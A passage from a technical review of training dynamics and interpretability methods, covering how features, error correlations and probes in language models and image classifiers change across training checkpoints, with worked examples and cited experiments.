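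A network's accuracy can drop by 75 or 93 points only if the network was right most of the time beforehand. These drops therefore show what successful networks depend on, but they don't show that networks with a flat loss were already using the same features. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stayed flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so getting some of the carries right helps little until the network has learned the other parts. If so, a network's performance hardly changes while it acquires features it will later depend on.

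### Swapping the pronouns

The Pythia models made it practical to intervene on training data, because their developers released the data, its exact order and 154 checkpoints for each model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used them in *Pythia* to study gender stereotypes. They took models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) from a checkpoint. They kept the text and its order the same, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% with the same change.

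In the main test, WinoBias, a model has to link a pronoun to one of the occupations in a sentence. Biderman and colleagues measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the pronoun that fits the stereotype. This happened less often after every swap, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. The models predicted words on a separate test about as well as before.

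Since the rest of the text stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between a model's stereotypes and the word counts in its training data, because collections of text that differ in their pronouns usually differ in many other ways.

But the experiment does not show what changed inside the models. A model might have weakened its links between occupations and gender, or become more likely to choose feminine pronouns whatever the occupation. On a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female occupations, a model that always chose the feminine pronoun would give the stereotyped answer half the time, so a general shift towards feminine pronouns could also cause a fall towards 50%. The reversal in the largest model is harder to explain this way.

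A broader problem with retraining is that the new network may learn different features from the old one, as Wunsch, Friese and colleagues (2018) point out in *Identifying the relevant dependencies of the neural network response*. This matters most when researchers retrain from scratch. Biderman and colleagues' retrained models shared at least 79% of their training with the originals, and most shared 93%, so they are better evidence about the originals than models retrained from scratch would be. But this also means the experiment tests only the effect of pronouns late in training.

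### Stopping a structure from forming

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on a structure inside the network while it was forming. They trained versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some parts of BERT's attention mechanism, called heads, come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to its verb, "builds", and another to its adjective, "ugly". In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and shortly afterwards the models improved sharply on a test of grammar.

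The timing suggested that the models needed syntactic attention to learn grammar, but other evidence pointed the other way. Among finished models trained with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. To test the link directly, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss on the hidden words, and $\gamma(x_i, x_j)$ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically related words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

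| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training made the models worse at grammar, even though the comparison across seeds had shown no link between the two. Perhaps all the ordinary models had as much syntactic attention as they needed, so the remaining differences did not matter. A correlation can reveal a factor's effect only to the extent that the factor varies.

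The scores support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The suppressed models chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, and Chen and colleagues report that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the necessary information. The penalty may also have had side effects, since grammatically related words are often neighbours and attention between them may have served other purposes.

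Brief suppression slightly lowered the loss, though the advantage disappeared with longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes early on with another useful strategy, which the models learned sooner when syntactic attention was unavailable. Prolonged suppression prevented the usual jump in syntactic attention even after the penalty ended. The same intervention can therefore have different effects at different checkpoints, so a single test on the finished model would have missed much of this.

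### Wrong answers with the right one inside

A network's errors can also stay much the same while the internal situation behind them changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters lists of six pairs, each matching a name with a task. After some distracting text, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The task for Anna is:". A probe tried to read the correct task from the model's internal activity. The researchers ran 400 trials at each of four checkpoints:

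| Training step | Wrong answers | Wrong answers where the probe was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) |

Guessing among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time. Early in training, the probe could seldom find the correct task when the model answered wrongly, but by the end it usually could. The number of wrong answers for which the probe found the correct task also tripled, so the rise in its success rate is not just a result of the model making fewer errors.

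Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against reading the table as a history of individual errors. The saved results do not identify the trials, so nobody can check whether the probe failed a given trial at step 1,000 and got it right at step 143,000. They also chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, so part of the rise could come from a better choice of layer.

The right answer can sometimes be identified from a model's scores even when the model picks the wrong option, so we also can't conclude that the model computed the right answer and then lost it on the way to the output. For example, suppose a network always scores its first option 0, and scores its second option −1 when that option is correct and −2 when it is not. The network always picks the first option, but the right answer can always be identified from its scores. In a separate test at the last checkpoint, a decoder given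 only the model's scores for the possible tasks did about as well on the model's errors as one given its final internal state, so the test found no sign that the information disappears between that state and the scores.

The researchers tested whether the activity could affect the answer by pushing it away from the model's wrong choice and towards the correct task. This corrected only 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, but 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of training. Random pushes of the same size corrected 5, 12 and 21 errors at those three points. From step 8,000 onwards, activity at the chosen layer could clearly change the answer, but this does not show that the model normally uses the same direction to choose its answer.

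Similar interventions can give very different results. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, using other tasks. A probe could read the relevant information almost perfectly from step 1,000 onwards. Yet pushing the models' activity along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the answers worse in four early combinations and better in one. At the threshold used, about two of the 48 tests would show an effect by chance.

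One difference between the studies is the size of the push. Xun's standard push had a length of 1, while Ravulapalli and Chadha's was half as long as the activity vector. Xun reports that where the push had no effect, changing its strength did not produce one, so size may not be the whole explanation. Either way, a failed push is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, because the best direction for reading information need not be the one later layers respond to.

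### Edits that mislead

The most serious objection to interventions is that they can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods of editing activity all moved it away from its natural range. To see how easily this can happen, suppose two numbers describe a network's activity, and natural inputs always produce points within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the second number from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

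Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activity by a matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect on the result. But an unnatural state can activate a pathway that the network never normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) stresses that such an edit may produce the behaviour the researcher predicted, and so appear to confirm a false account of how the network works. In a real network, researchers have no independent record of which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

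Researchers can reduce this risk by checking how far their edits move the activity. Grant and colleagues trained one editing method to stay closer to the natural range without making it less accurate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that edits to the language model Gemma 3 changed the overall size of the activity by no more than 10%, about as much as it varies between ordinary inputs. Edits at different positions in the text moved the activity by similar amounts, but only those at one particular position affected the model's stated confidence, which general disruption would not explain. Changing the training data largely avoids the problem, because the retrained network runs without edits.

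Ablation can also break more than its target. Chen and colleagues point out that a structure may have become useless but remain so entangled with others that removing it does damage. The resulting drop in performance would not show that the network relies on what the structure represents.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2, a 2024 language model. They split the model's activity into thousands of components and ranked these by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Removing components that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. As controls, removing components that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still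 answered "true" or "false" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. But nearly all the flips in one test went from "true" to "false", and the model became no more accurate. The components clearly affect the answer, but these results don't show that they control whether the model is honest.

The features a network represents most strongly need not matter most to its outputs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activity.

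This was partly because the networks learned the easy feature first. Teaching them the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Features present in half of the training examples also took up more of the variation than equally difficult features present in a tenth. In one image task, however, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some small networks also represented the hard feature slightly more strongly when trained with the common optimizer Adam and dropout, which randomly switches off units.

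According to these findings, a feature that a network learns early may dominate its activity even if it matters no more than the others. This can mislead anyone who follows errors through training. If a property correlates strongly with errors early on, and the corresponding feature later dominates the finished network's activity, they may take that dominance as confirmation that the network relies mainly on that feature.

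The bias also affects interventions. Lampinen and colleagues found that they could flip the networks' answers about either feature without changing those about the other, so both representations controlled the output. But flipping the hard feature took a much smaller edit. Someone who applied edits of the same size to both might conclude that the network relied more on the hard feature. Scaling each edit to the natural difference in activity between inputs with and without the feature makes the comparison fairer.

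An intervention may also show that some activity affects a model's output without showing what information that activity carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out that changing activity in a vision model may alter its count of objects either because the activity carries the count or because it passes on some intermediate signal. Probes can help distinguish between the two, so causal tests do not make other evidence redundant.

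### What correlations still offer

An intervention tests only what researchers thought of changing. The pronoun swap covered one kind of word in models of four sizes. Naidu and colleagues carried out more than 18,000 training runs but tested removing only a few features. With one record of a model's errors, a researcher can check hundreds of properties at every checkpoint with little computation. Some of the properties will correlate with errors by chance, but the others give researchers more to test.

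Correlations can also answer practical questions by themselves. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier at night needs to know that it misclassifies 40% of dark photographs, regardless of whether the cause is darkness, branches or lost detail. The cause matters when they want to fix the problem, because brightening the pictures would make the darkness network worse and not help the other two.

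Wunsch and colleagues offer a test that needs little computation and falls between correlation and full intervention. They calculate how strongly a network's output responds to a tiny change in each input, and average the size of the response over many examples. In an artificial task with two input numbers, they repeated this at every training step. The network first became sensitive to each number separately, and this sensitivity began to decline after about 50 steps. Sensitivity to the combination of the two grew later, at about the same time as a second rise in performance, though they did not claim that one caused the other. The method can miss reliance on a sharp threshold. If the darkness network switches from "pigeon" to "owl" at a certain brightness, a tiny change makes no difference to its output for most photographs.

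*Pythia* also reports a correlation that an intervention could test. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on certain arithmetic and trivia questions began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data, but only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models. Biderman and colleagues found it by counting terms and testing checkpoints. Repeating a stretch of training with extra mentions of some of the terms would show whether frequency itself raises accuracy or whether questions about common terms are easier for some other reason.

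## Whether a fading correlation means a feature has been dropped

Early in training, a language model's loss on a word depends almost entirely on how rare the word is. This correlation later weakens, which could mean that the model has stopped using word frequency. It could also mean that the model uses frequency as much as before but has better evidence to add to it, or that frequency has become part of predictions that draw on the whole context. Similar explanations are possible for the classifier whose error gap between dark and light photographs shrank from 20 points to 4. Such gaps also tend to shrink when errors of every kind become rarer.

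### Longer and longer sequences

Michaelov and colleagues provide the most detailed trajectories. They recorded the log-probability each model gave to the actual next word. The model's loss on that word, or surprisal, is minus this number, so a correlation of 0.9 between log-probability and log frequency is also a correlation of 0.9 between loss and rarity, measured as minus log frequency. The correlations are therefore error correlations, although Michaelov and colleagues describe them in terms of predictions.

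The team computed these correlations for 1,418 checkpoints, using 77,999 words in sentences from the web. None of the sentences appeared in the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them. Each word was at least the fifth in its sentence, so its 5-gram probability could be calculated from the four words before it.

Most of the models were transformers, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. To see whether the results depended on the transformer design, the researchers also trained 18 small models, six each of a Pythia-style transformer, Mamba, and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier words. Models with the same seed received the same text in the same order, whatever their architecture.

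The correlation with word frequency peaked first, and the correlations with longer n-grams peaked later, in order of length. Chang, Tu and Bergen had found this order in one small transformer. As the losses became more correlated with longer n-grams, they became less correlated with shorter ones, and this decline was greater in larger models. Small models' losses ended up correlating with longer n-grams almost as strongly as large models' did, but they remained more correlated with shorter ones. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the 18 matched models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps, so large models of these types could still develop differently.

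Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found a similar order without using correlations. They measured how far the predictions of a small two-layer transformer were from the 2-gram frequencies in its training data. The mismatch reached its minimum, 0.43 bits per token, at around step 900. Over the next few thousand steps, the model became much better at completing common sequences of three and four tokens.

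They also erased the model's information about each token's position, which raised the loss only after step 900. A model that predicts from the current token alone doesn't use word order, so this result supports what the correlations suggest about the early stage.

It is less clear why short sequences come first. Researchers usually attribute the order to a bias towards simple patterns, but *Position* (2026) points out that the bias may instead be towards patterns that are unusually common in the data, many of which happen to be simple.

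### Frequency after its peak

Common words also tend to have high 5-gram probabilities, so the trajectories for the two properties overlap. To separate them, Michaelov and colleagues used the regression described earlier, with frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity to the context as predictors. Its coefficients went through three phases in every model:

1. The coefficient for frequency rose steeply from about zero, while the one for 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero.
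2. The coefficient for frequency fell and the one for 5-gram probability climbed.
3. Both changed more slowly and began to level off.

When frequency was at its peak, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in log-probability, depending on the model. This share then dropped but stayed at 50% or more, even in the largest models.

The coefficient for frequency also stayed positive after the raw correlation fell. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models still give common words more probability than the previous four words justify. If so, the models never dropped frequency, but both the fall in the correlation and the positive coefficient are hard to interpret.

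A correlation can fall without any change in how a model uses frequency. Suppose a word's log-probability is the sum of its log frequency $F$ and an independent contribution $C$ from the context. If $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_C$ are their standard deviations, the correlation between log-probability and frequency is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_F}{\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_C^2}}.$$

With $\sigma_F = 1$, the correlation is 0.89 when $\sigma_C$ is 0.5 and 0.45 when $\sigma_C$ is 2. It halves because context matters more, even though a word that is ten times as common still gets ten times the probability, other things being equal. The regression coefficient for frequency also halves if researchers rescale all the variables to the same spread, as Michaelov and colleagues did in their main analysis.

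A positive coefficient, on the other hand, does not prove that a model favours common words too much. The 5-gram probabilities are rough estimates from counts, and they ignore everything more than four words back. Consider a perfect predictor whose log-probabilities $T$ have a correlation of 0.5 with log frequency $F$. If the 5-gram estimate $G$ equals $T$ plus independent noise of the same variance, then $G$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $T$ and 0.35 with $F$. The rescaled coefficient for frequency is

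$$\beta_F = \frac{r_{TF} - r_{TG}\,r_{FG}}{1 - r_{FG}^2} = \frac{0.5 - 0.71 \times 0.35}{1 - 0.35^2} \approx 0.29.$$

This predictor has no bias towards common words. Frequency gets a positive coefficient only because it helps offset the noise in the 5-gram estimates. The late coefficients are therefore consistent with a lasting reliance on frequency but don't establish it.

### A 2-gram predictor inside the model

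A more direct approach is to look inside later checkpoints for the early way of predicting. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (a bigram is a 2-gram), Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for a small set of parameters that would predict the next token from the current one alone if every other parameter were zero.

They froze the model and gave each parameter a number between 0 and 1 to multiply it by. They then trained these numbers, which together form a mask $M$, to minimise

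$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x), \text{MaskedModel}_M(x)\big) + \lambda \frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|},$$

where $P(x)$ is the 2-gram distribution for text $x$. The first term rewards the masked model for imitating 2-gram predictions. The second is the average of the numbers in the mask, so it penalises keeping many parameters. The procedure gradually forces every number towards 0 or 1, so by the end it has either removed or kept each parameter. The search left out the parameters that turn tokens into internal activity and back again.

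In models of up to a billion parameters, Chang and Bergen found subnetworks whose surprisals correlated with those of a 2-gram model at more than 0.95. About 10 million parameters were enough for nearly the best match, regardless of model size. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the eligible parameters reached a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The first MLP layer contained more of the subnetwork's parameters than any other. MLP layers process each position in the text separately, so they are a natural place for predictions based only on the current token.

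When they repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of this model, they still found the subnetworks after the full model had stopped behaving like a 2-gram predictor. The subnetworks' match with 2-gram predictions peaked at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's. The model was apparently still getting better at storing 2-gram statistics while its outputs were moving away from them.

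After that, the statistics became somewhat harder to extract. A subnetwork of 500,000 parameters reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly reused these parameters for more nuanced predictions.

Because this method trains the mask to produce 2-gram predictions, it might, like a flexible probe, build a predictor from useful parts instead of finding one that the model uses. Chang and Bergen could even find such subnetworks in untrained models, particularly after inserting a trained model's token parameters, although the match was usually worse. Removing the subnetworks from finished models severely damaged their predictions, so the parameters clearly matter, but they overlap heavily with the parameters that matter most for the model's general performance. The damage therefore doesn't show that the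 finished model makes a separate 2-gram prediction as an intermediate step.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that features in general often persist. They trained a separate network to describe a Pythia model's activity at 32 checkpoints using one shared list of features, and recorded how strongly each feature was present at each checkpoint. Most features that appeared during training remained for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features already present in the untrained network mostly decayed.

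Around step 1,000, the direction that represented a typical feature turned by nearly 90 degrees. A researcher who trained a probe before this point and applied it afterwards might conclude that the model had lost the feature, when the model still represented it in a different direction.

### Dogs with the colours of goldfish

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) changed the inputs to image classifiers to study how the classifiers use simple pixel statistics. The simplest of these is each pixel's average value across the images in a class. Next are covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Edges and shapes depend on more complex relations among many pixels.

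If a network uses only the simple statistics, it should answer "goldfish" when a picture of a dog is changed to have the statistics of goldfish pictures. It should also be no less accurate when everything except the simple statistics is removed from its inputs.

Belrose and colleagues call the first kind of edit grafting. One version handles each pixel separately. If $F_{\text{dog}}(x)$ is the fraction of dog pictures in which a pixel has a value of at most $x$, the edit replaces $x$ with

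$$F_{\text{goldfish}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{dog}}(x)\big).$$

If a pixel is redder than in 90% of dog pictures, for example, it becomes redder than in 90% of goldfish pictures. The result still looks like a dog, but with slightly reddish fur. Another version also transfers the covariances. For a single pixel, it reduces to

$$x' = \frac{\sigma_{\text{goldfish}}}{\sigma_{\text{dog}}}(x - \mu_{\text{dog}}) + \mu_{\text{goldfish}},$$

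where $\mu$ is the average value and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If these are 100 and 20 for dogs and 150 and 40 for goldfish, a value of 110 becomes 170.

For the second test, they generated new images that matched the averages, or the averages and covariances, of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. Handwritten digits made this way are still easy to recognise, but images based on the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes, frogs or ships.

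The researchers trained two modern types of classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested the checkpoints on the altered ones. Between roughly steps 16 and 4,096 ($2^4$ and $2^{12}$), the networks tended to classify the altered images by their grafted pixel values, and the effect peaked near step 512 ($2^9$). When the edit included covariances, one type of network assigned images to the grafted class more than 40% of the time at its peak, compared with 10% by chance. Later in training, the networks stopped classifying by the grafted statistics, and the rate often fell below chance, as expected if a network correctly classifies the dog.

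Accuracy on the generated images also rose and then fell. It peaked earlier and lower for images with only the right averages than for images that also had the right covariances. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell very little, probably because the simple statistics are enough to generate a realistic digit.

The generated images are the more informative test. In a grafted picture, the colours suggest a goldfish and the shape suggests a dog, so a network that classifies it as a dog may still give the colours some weight. A generated image has no dog in it to override the colours, so a network that still used the simple statistics in the same way should be able to classify it.

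The decline on these images therefore suggests that the networks changed how they used the statistics, and did not merely add better evidence. But the images are unlike anything in the training data, and their lack of clear edges might push a network late in training toward the wrong class.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) used more natural test images. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves. In textures, the strengths of the waves determine how pairs of pixels vary together, and the alignment of the waves produces edges and other complex structure. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches with the wave strengths of one material and the wave alignment of the other.

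At first the network judged patches by wave strength and did about as well on these mixed patches as on real ones. Later it did worse on the mixed patches than on real ones, so it had begun to use alignment. This shows that the network added a feature, but not whether it stopped using the old one.

### The second fall in loss

Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test on the Pythia language models. They generated two kinds of meaningless text, one in which each token depended only on the one before it, with the same 2-gram frequencies as the training data, and one in which tokens matched only their overall frequencies in that data.

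On both kinds of text, the models' loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256 and then rose until about step 1,024, much as accuracy on the altered images rose and then fell. The loss then fell again, though in the smaller models it eventually rose again.

Belrose and colleagues propose that the second fall in loss came from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text being processed, rather than from relearning 2-gram statistics that the models had forgotten during the rise. They checked this in the largest Pythia model by measuring its loss at each position in the generated 2-gram text. Early in training, the loss was about the same at every position. After step 8,000, it fell steadily from earlier to later positions, as it should if the model was working out the statistics as it went along.

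Hoogland and colleagues traced a mechanism that could produce this effect in their small transformer. After the model learned 2-grams and common longer sequences, it formed induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In text generated from 2-gram frequencies, the token that followed earlier is a good guide to what comes next.

At step 200, a model may predict the next token from statistics stored in its parameters, and much later it may reach the same loss by inferring those statistics from the preceding text. So the return of a faded correlation doesn't show that the original feature has returned.

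The rise in loss between the two falls is also ambiguous. Belrose and colleagues speculate that the models lose the simple statistics as they learn more sophisticated features, and that larger models have more capacity to keep both. But the subnetworks in the billion-parameter Pythia model were still improving at this stage and did not peak until around step 4,000. The model may have kept the statistics, and its loss on the generated text may have risen because it had begun to predict coherent sentences.

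### Keeping the successes without the sensitivity

The image results seem to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks keep the success they share with a linear classifier, even after training has taken them far beyond it. Linear classifiers rely on much the same simple statistics that Belrose and colleagues manipulated, so it seems odd that networks would keep that success but stop responding to those statistics.

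The two results can both be true, because one concerns ordinary images and the other concerns altered ones. Take the collection of 450 dark owls, 50 light owls, 450 light pigeons and 50 dark pigeons. Suppose an early checkpoint goes entirely by darkness and a late one goes entirely by outline, which it never gets wrong:

| | Early checkpoint (darkness) | Late checkpoint (outline) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 birds that darkness classifies correctly | 900 | 900 |
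| Right on the other 100 birds | 0 | 100 |
| Right on the 450 dark owls after brightening | 0 | 450 |

The late checkpoint has kept all the early successes, so by Nakkiran and colleagues' measure it has retained everything that the darkness rule contributed. But an intervention shows that nothing of the rule is left, because the checkpoint no longer responds to darkness at all.

This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in their networks, which differed from those Belrose and colleagues tested. To find out, researchers would have to measure both retained success and sensitivity to grafting at the same checkpoints.

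Networks can also learn without the simple statistics. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), a follow-up study, found that networks of several designs consistently had more difficulty learning from images that had been edited so that every class had the same average pixel values. When the edit also equalised the classes' covariances, some networks eventually reached a lower loss than on the original images, because the edit had accidentally introduced more complex clues to the class.

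### Dropped, outweighed or absorbed

A feature whose correlation with errors has faded may be in one of three situations. Suppose a network that once relied only on overall darkness now classifies nearly all the owls and pigeons correctly.

- **Dropped:** it goes by outline, and darkness has no effect on its output.
- **Outweighed:** it still counts darkness as evidence for "owl", but gives outline three times the weight.
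- **Absorbed:** it goes by how dark the bird is compared with its background, so it still uses brightness, but only as part of a richer feature.

Let $d$ be 1 for a dark photograph and −1 for a light one, and let $o$ be 1 for the outline of an owl and −1 for that of a pigeon. In the outweighed case, the network's score for "owl" is $d + 3o$, and it outputs "owl" when the score is positive. Brightening a dark owl lowers the score from 4 to 2, so the output stays the same. If something hides the outline, so that $o = 0$, the same change lowers the score from 1 to −1 and the output becomes "pigeon".

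Three tests on a photograph of a dark owl tell the cases apart:

| Change | Dropped | Outweighed | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel equally | No effect | Score falls, answer stays the same | No effect |
| Hide the outline, then brighten every pixel equally | Brightening has no effect | Brightening changes the answer | Brightening has no effect |
| Brighten the bird and darken the background, keeping the average the same | No effect | No effect | Score changes |

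Someone who made only the first change and recorded only the answers would think in every case that the network had dropped darkness. Researchers therefore need to record scores, remove the competing evidence, and change the feature in combination with others. This last change is the hardest to design because they have to guess what the richer feature might be.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a language model in which other computations come to outweigh a tendency to copy a repeated name. The test sentences name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went to a shop, and John handed a drink to" should be "Mary". At training step 2,000, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters ranked the correct name above the repeated one only 32% of the time. Later in training, it did so almost every time. The early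 errors came partly from attention heads that copied the repeated name.

To test whether the model still had this tendency, Dahiya and Blondin replaced its internal activity at the first "John" with random activity of the same size. This raised the correct name's score relative to the wrong name's by 2.15 at step 2,000 and by 2.08 at the end of training. The first "John" still pushed the model towards the wrong name about as strongly as before, although the errors had almost disappeared.

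The main change they identified was in another head, which lowers the score of a repeated name. At step 2,000 this head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", and by the end of training that had risen to 93%. When they copied the finished head's parameters into the early model, the model's average preference switched to the correct name. Copying the parameters closed 35% of the gap between the early and finished models, and 68% and 41% of the gap in two larger models.

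There is strong evidence that the model learned to counteract the wrong name. It is less certain that the copying stayed the same, because the random replacement erases all the information at that position.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found a less clear-cut example. They trained small language models on ordinary text mixed with comparisons of countries by area. At each checkpoint, they predicted the model's choice from how often each country had appeared in training, the order of the countries in the question, and their true areas. Early on, the models tended to choose the country that had appeared more often. This tendency peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000.

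The correlation faded even in models that never learned to compare areas. Those models ended up favouring whichever country came first, or whichever came last, so a fading correlation may only mean that a model has replaced one bad rule with another.

In models that did learn the task, accuracy late in training was still higher when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. Chan and colleagues conclude that training reduces the reliance on frequency but never eliminates it. However, larger countries also tend to be mentioned more often (a correlation of 0.62), so the difference in area is probably greater on average when the larger country is also the more frequently mentioned one. That would make those questions easier. To rule this out, they could compare accuracy on pairs with similar differences in area.

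They did intervene on the training data, by selecting text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. This greatly weakened the early preference for familiar countries and helped the models learn the task sooner. Frequency in the data therefore seems to cause the early phase, although the selected text may have differed in other ways.

Absorption is harder to demonstrate, partly because a good language model must reproduce word frequencies whether or not it represents them separately. If $p(w \mid h)$ is the probability of word $w$ after context $h$, the word's overall frequency is

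$$p(w) = \sum_h p(h)\,p(w \mid h).$$

If a model gets every $p(w \mid h)$ right, its predictions averaged over contexts will match the token frequencies, even if no component stores them. Ge and colleagues found that the average predictions of two Pythia models came close to the true token frequencies early in training. This match doesn't show whether a model stores frequencies and adjusts them to fit the context, or makes predictions that average out to those frequencies without storing them.

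Researchers could investigate whether the model still uses word frequency separately by continuing to train a late checkpoint with many extra mentions of a rare word, all in recipes. If it does, the word should become slightly more likely everywhere, including in legal documents. If frequency has become part of the model's contextual predictions, the word should become more likely mainly in recipes and similar text.

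The claim that a network has dropped a feature is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that the feature has no effect under any relevant conditions. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) showed that a feature's absence from the output can be misleading. They trained small networks to compress 16 numbers into four and then reconstruct the original 16. They then trained the networks to stop outputting one of these 16 features while still outputting the rest.

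In one version, only the output side of the network could change. The output for the feature became almost useless for telling whether the feature was present. But when the researchers restored a single parameter to its earlier value, the output was higher for an input with the feature than for one without it 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had kept the information, although its output had stopped reflecting it.

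When the part of the network that compresses the input could also change, restoring the same parameter brought no improvement. A simple probe could no longer find the feature, although more flexible ones still found traces of it. Samanta and colleagues found that training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken the feature's representation, so a network may lose a feature as a side effect of improving at something else. They suppressed the feature deliberately in a very small network, so the experiment doesn't show how often features fade this way during ordinary training.

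The image classifiers that Belrose and colleagues studied are better candidates for having dropped a feature, since they stopped responding correctly even to generated images that contained little except the simple statistics. Researchers could check this by freezing a late checkpoint and training only a new output layer on the generated images. If it classified new generated images well, the statistics would still be decodable from the frozen layers, and only the original output layer would have stopped using them in the old way.

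## Whether early correlations predict what the finished model relies on

Suppose a network is trained to tell owls from pigeons on photographs of 450 dark owls, 50 light owls, 450 light pigeons and 50 dark pigeons. An early checkpoint that classifies them by darkness gets only the light owls and dark pigeons wrong. These 100 photographs are counterexamples to the shortcut, because their brightness points to the wrong species. The correlation between counterexamples and errors may disappear when the network learns outlines. But the early reliance on darkness may also determine what the network learns later, because the 900 photographs it already classifies correctly do little to push it towards outlines.

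The size of this effect is easy to estimate. With the usual loss for classifiers, each photograph pushes on the parameters in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. An untrained network gives each species 50%, so if outline always indicates the species, the 1,000 photographs push towards using it with a total force of 500. Once the network has learned that darkness is right 90% of the time, the force is

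$$900 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.9 = 180.$$

If only 10 of the photographs were counterexamples, the network would learn to give 99% probability to the label that darkness suggests, and the force would drop to about 20. With no counterexamples, the force would approach zero. An early shortcut therefore slows the learning of outlines, and the delay is much longer when counterexamples are rare.

### How a shortcut takes over

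Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out when this happens in a two-layer network. They treated each example as the sum of a core feature, which always goes with the label, a shortcut feature and random noise. In the first phase of training, the network is nearly linear, and each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$. For dark owls, the contributions are proportional to

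$$\text{outline: } \lVert v_c \rVert^2\, \frac{n_{\text{owl}}}{n}\, t, \qquad \text{darkness: } \lVert v_s \rVert^2\, \frac{n_{\text{dark owl}} - n_{\text{dark pigeon}}}{n}\, t,$$

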